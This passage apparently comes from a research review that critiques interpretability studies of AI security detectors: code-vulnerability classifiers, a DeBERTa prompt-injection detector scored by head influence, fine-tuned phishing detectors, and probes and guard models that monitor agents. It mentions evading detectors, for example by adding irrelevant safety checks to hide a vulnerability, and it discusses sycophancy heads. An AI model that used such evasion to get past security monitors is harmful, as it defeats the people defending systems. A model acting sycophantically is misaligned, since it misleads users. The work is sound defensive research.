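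If Gemma-2-2b behaves like its larger relative, bounds checks barely affect its verdict, even though its safety detectors supposedly recognise them. Nobody has tested this, and the two models differ in training as well as size.

Al Atiiq and colleagues predict that an attacker could hide a vulnerability by adding irrelevant safety checks, which would activate the safety detectors. A researcher could test their theory by adding such a check to vulnerable functions and comparing its effect with that of an equally long line that contains no check. If the theory is right, the check should move the margin towards "safe", and this effect should mostly disappear when the researcher holds the proposed heads at their values from the comparison run. Holding random heads from the same layers should make much less difference.

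The direction of the effect matters when naming a head. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) calls a head "safe-promoting" only if removing it reduces the model's preference for safe code over vulnerable code. Al Atiiq's heads were named based on attention statistics instead.

Another useful test is to remove the flaw and check whether the detector's verdict changes. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five earlier detectors. On average, about 84% of the edits that removed the features responsible for a vulnerability left the "vulnerable" verdict unchanged. A circuit might accurately explain such a detector's verdict without having anything to do with the vulnerability.

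### An influence score for a prompt-injection detector

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, studied a publicly available detector based on DeBERTa, a 12-layer encoder. They ran it on about 30,000 prompts, two thirds of them benign. For head $h$ in layer $k$, they define the influence score as

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\,C_{k,h}\,\alpha_k.$$

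The first factor, $\Delta_{k,h}$, is the head's direct logit attribution, positive for "injection" and negative for "benign". $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is that layer's share among all layers. The score is meant to be high only for heads that push towards one class and also contribute a lot to the residual stream.

To calculate the shares, they measure how close a component's output $z$ comes to the total $r$:

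$$\text{proximity}(z,r) = \max(\lVert r\rVert_1 - \lVert z-r\rVert_1,\ 0),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each share is the component's proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. Suppose a layer has three heads that write vectors with two entries, and the first entry is the direction that favours "injection". Their total is (3, 1).

| Head | Output | $\Delta$ | Proximity | Share, $C$ | $\Delta \times C$ |
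|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| B | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Head B cancels a quarter of head A's push towards "injection", but its influence score is zero because its output points away from the layer's total. The score can therefore miss heads that oppose the rest of their layer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. The score also counts the size of a head's output twice, since a longer output already increases $\Delta$.

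The direct attribution ignores DeBERTa's repeated normalisation and nonlinear readout, so even the sign of $\Delta$ can be wrong. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that earlier layers may represent information in a different format from the final layer.

### Six heads with a small effect

Bouger and colleagues then ablated the six heads that mattered most for correctly detected attacks, and separately the six that mattered most for benign prompts correctly classified as benign. They chose each set in three ways: by influence score, by direct attribution alone, and by contribution alone.

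| Heads chosen for | Chosen by | Fall in F1 | Attack detections lost | Correct benign verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Influence score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Attacks | Attribution alone | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Attacks | Contribution alone | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Benign prompts | Influence score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Benign prompts | Attribution alone | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| Benign prompts | Contribution alone | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

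A negative number in the last column means the detector cleared more benign prompts correctly after the ablation. Ablating the heads selected by influence score affected attack detection more than ablating those selected by the simpler measures, but the effect was still small. F1 fell from about 0.912 to 0.898, and the detector missed only about 3% of the attacks it had caught before.

For benign prompts, direct attribution alone gave the largest fall in F1, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the combined score causes the most damage. None of the three methods found heads that were clearly necessary for recognising benign prompts. Removing the heads chosen by influence score reduced correct benign verdicts by only 9, out of more than 20,000, but reduced correct detections by 138. This would be expected if the detector answers "benign" by default and depends little on any particular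 head to do so.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate for the six that were removed. This is plausible, but the six heads may also matter little. Comparing each head's exact direct effect with the total effect of removing it would show how much self-repair there is.

The study also needs a comparison with random heads. Huang compared the selected heads in GPT-2 Small with 1,000 random sets of the same size, and with 1,000 more that matched their layers. The same comparison for DeBERTa would show whether a fall of 0.014 is unusual. Huang also found a programming mistake that would invalidate any such test. If the code sets part of the attention layer's output to zero after the output matrix has mixed the heads, it removes a mixture of contributions from different heads instead of one head's output. In GPT-2 Small, effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.06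 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the top five heads had no heads in common.

### The detector's mistakes

Bouger and colleagues kept the detector's errors, which is a strength of their study. Head 11.6 had an average influence of 0.13 towards "injection" on false alarms, compared with 0.03 on correctly detected attacks. If this head causes the false alarms, replacing its output with a value from a similar benign prompt should correct many of them without losing many real detections.

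*InjecGuard* (2024) provides suitable prompts for this test. Its NotInject dataset contains harmless prompts with words common in attacks, so it can help distinguish a response to those words from a response to an actual injection.

They also found that the total influence scores of correctly cleared prompts formed three groups, which they interpret as different internal routes to a benign verdict. But the prompts in these groups have median lengths of 2,103, 313 and 115 characters, so a single mechanism whose influence score changes with prompt length could produce the same pattern. To show that the routes differ, a researcher would need to find heads whose removal affects one group much more than another, even among prompts of similar length.

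The detector could also use the source of each prompt as a shortcut. The test prompts came from a larger collection, of which 30% are injections. One set of injection datasets from Microsoft supplies 30.2% of that collection, so most attacks may share a source, while most benign prompts come from ordinary instruction datasets. The detector's training data also included one of the smaller collections in the test set.

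*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests for this problem in other classifiers of malicious prompts by retraining them with one dataset left out at a time. If a feature's weight shrinks sharply or changes sign, its usefulness probably depended on the omitted dataset. A similar check for attention heads would test whether each head has the same effect on attacks from every source.

### Three phishing detectors

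In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to label emails "SPAM" or "LEGIT". They trained one version of each model only on emails from Enron, an American energy company, and another on a mixture of Enron emails, the older SpamAssassin collection and more recent phishing emails. The table gives F1 scores before and after training.

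| Model | Enron test, before | Enron test, after Enron training | Mixed test, before | Mixed test, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Llama's scores of 0.78 and 0.66 come from different test sets, so the difference between them isn't enough to show that the mixed training data harmed Llama. Bobe and colleagues interpret it as a failure to cope with varied data. On the mixed test, training improved Llama from 0.59 to 0.66. Llama did gain much less from mixed training than Gemma, at least with the one set of training settings used for the main comparison. To show that the mixture harmed Llama, they would need to test both trained versions on the same emails. They say that they did this, but the paper's results don't include those scores.

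They also trained the models to list warning signs before giving a verdict. Llama's F1 score was 0.73, higher than after ordinary mixed training, but its accuracy was lower, at 57% instead of 68%. The two experiments may have calculated F1 differently, so it is hard to tell whether this training helped.

The search for mislabelled emails is useful, but its result is hard to reconcile with the model's test accuracy. Bobe and colleagues found obvious scams labelled as legitimate, including one that began by asking for the reader's "confidence in this transaction", and then used the trained Gemma model to look for more. The model's confident predictions contradicted 18% of the labels in the three collections, but its predictions had matched 91% of the labels in the mixed test set, which came from the same collections. People should check a random sample of the flagged emails before anyone relies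 on the estimated rate of labelling errors.

Bobe and colleagues used SHAP, an input attribution method, to explain Gemma's mistakes. In a newsletter that Gemma wrongly called legitimate, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction towards "LEGIT", while "FREE" and "SPONSOR" pushed it towards "SPAM". They conclude that Gemma learned from the Enron emails to associate a professional style with legitimacy. The examples make this a reasonable hypothesis. One could test it directly by rewriting phishing emails in a professional style, keeping the request and link the same, and checking whether Gemma misses more of them. Comparing versions of Gemma trained with and without the Enron emails would show whether those emails are responsible.

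### What the phishing heatmaps can't show

Bobe and colleagues name three attention heads after the warning signs they seem to detect. Head 6.5 is the "Generic Greeting Detector", head 5.6 the "Threat Detector" and head 2.15 the "Suspicious Link Detector". The researchers compared the heads' attention on a legitimate email with their attention on a version containing one added warning sign. For example, head 2.15 linked the word "here" to the start of a numerical web address. The researchers say this "provides a direct causal link" between the head and the security feature.

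The comparison is a good way to find candidate heads, because each pair of emails differs in only one respect. It shows that the added text changed the head's attention, but not that this attention affected the verdict, since the study didn't ablate or patch any heads. For this reason, Kadem and Zheng don't count visualising attention as mechanistic interpretability.

Some of the pattern may also have little to do with phishing. Head 2.15 produced a bright diagonal line across the parts of the web address, which could just mean it attends to the current token or a nearby one. Testing the head on a phone number or an ordinary sentence would show whether the pattern is specific to suspicious links.

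*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) shows that attention can be misleading. It looked for heads responsible for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Two heads that the researchers expected to specialise in particular kinds of sycophancy had almost no effect when ablated. Only ablation revealed the head that was most specific to sycophancy in the study.

Bobe and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning turned the heads into specialised detectors, but they didn't examine the same heads before fine-tuning. This would be easy to check, because their training method, QLoRA, left the original weights fixed and added small adjustments to the query and value matrices. Running the same emails with those adjustments switched off would show whether the attention patterns were already there.

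If the patterns are new, the next step would be to restore the original query weights in head 2.15 alone. If training made this head an important link detector, restoring them should lower the "SPAM" margin much more for emails with suspicious links than for similar emails without them. Restoring the query weights of other heads should have a smaller effect. Even then, head 2.15 might account for only a small part of the classification, so the researchers should report the size of the effect.

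### Detectors built from internal signals

A security team can use attention heads to detect attacks without knowing whether those heads cause the model's behaviour. *BASIS* (2026) trains sparse probes on attention measurements from individual heads to predict whether a prompt contains an injection and whether the model will follow it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) uses learned features as inputs to small classifiers that detect buggy code.

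This approach can recover information that is missing from a detector's verdict. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tested three guard models, which check whether an AI agent's actions are safe, on pairs of action records in which only one record involved unsafe use of a tool. The guards' own scores ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, but rankings based on their internal values were up to 94% accurate.

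Probes can also learn shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes can pass standard tests by tracking how far an agent has got in a conversation and how much text it has just read. The paper recommends training on clean runs of the same tasks and on harmless text that resembles an attack. This training removed most of the shortcut in applications the probe had seen during training. In new applications it still reduced false alarms, but attack detection depended on the model and the method for setting the alert threshold.

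Changing the detector itself requires evidence of what causes its behaviour. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) searches toxicity classifiers for heads that are important for accuracy and heads that are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, then suppresses the vulnerable ones. A team could try the same with a phishing or injection detector, but it would then have to measure accuracy on ordinary inputs and on new attacks, because a head that helps one attack succeed may also be needed to detect another.
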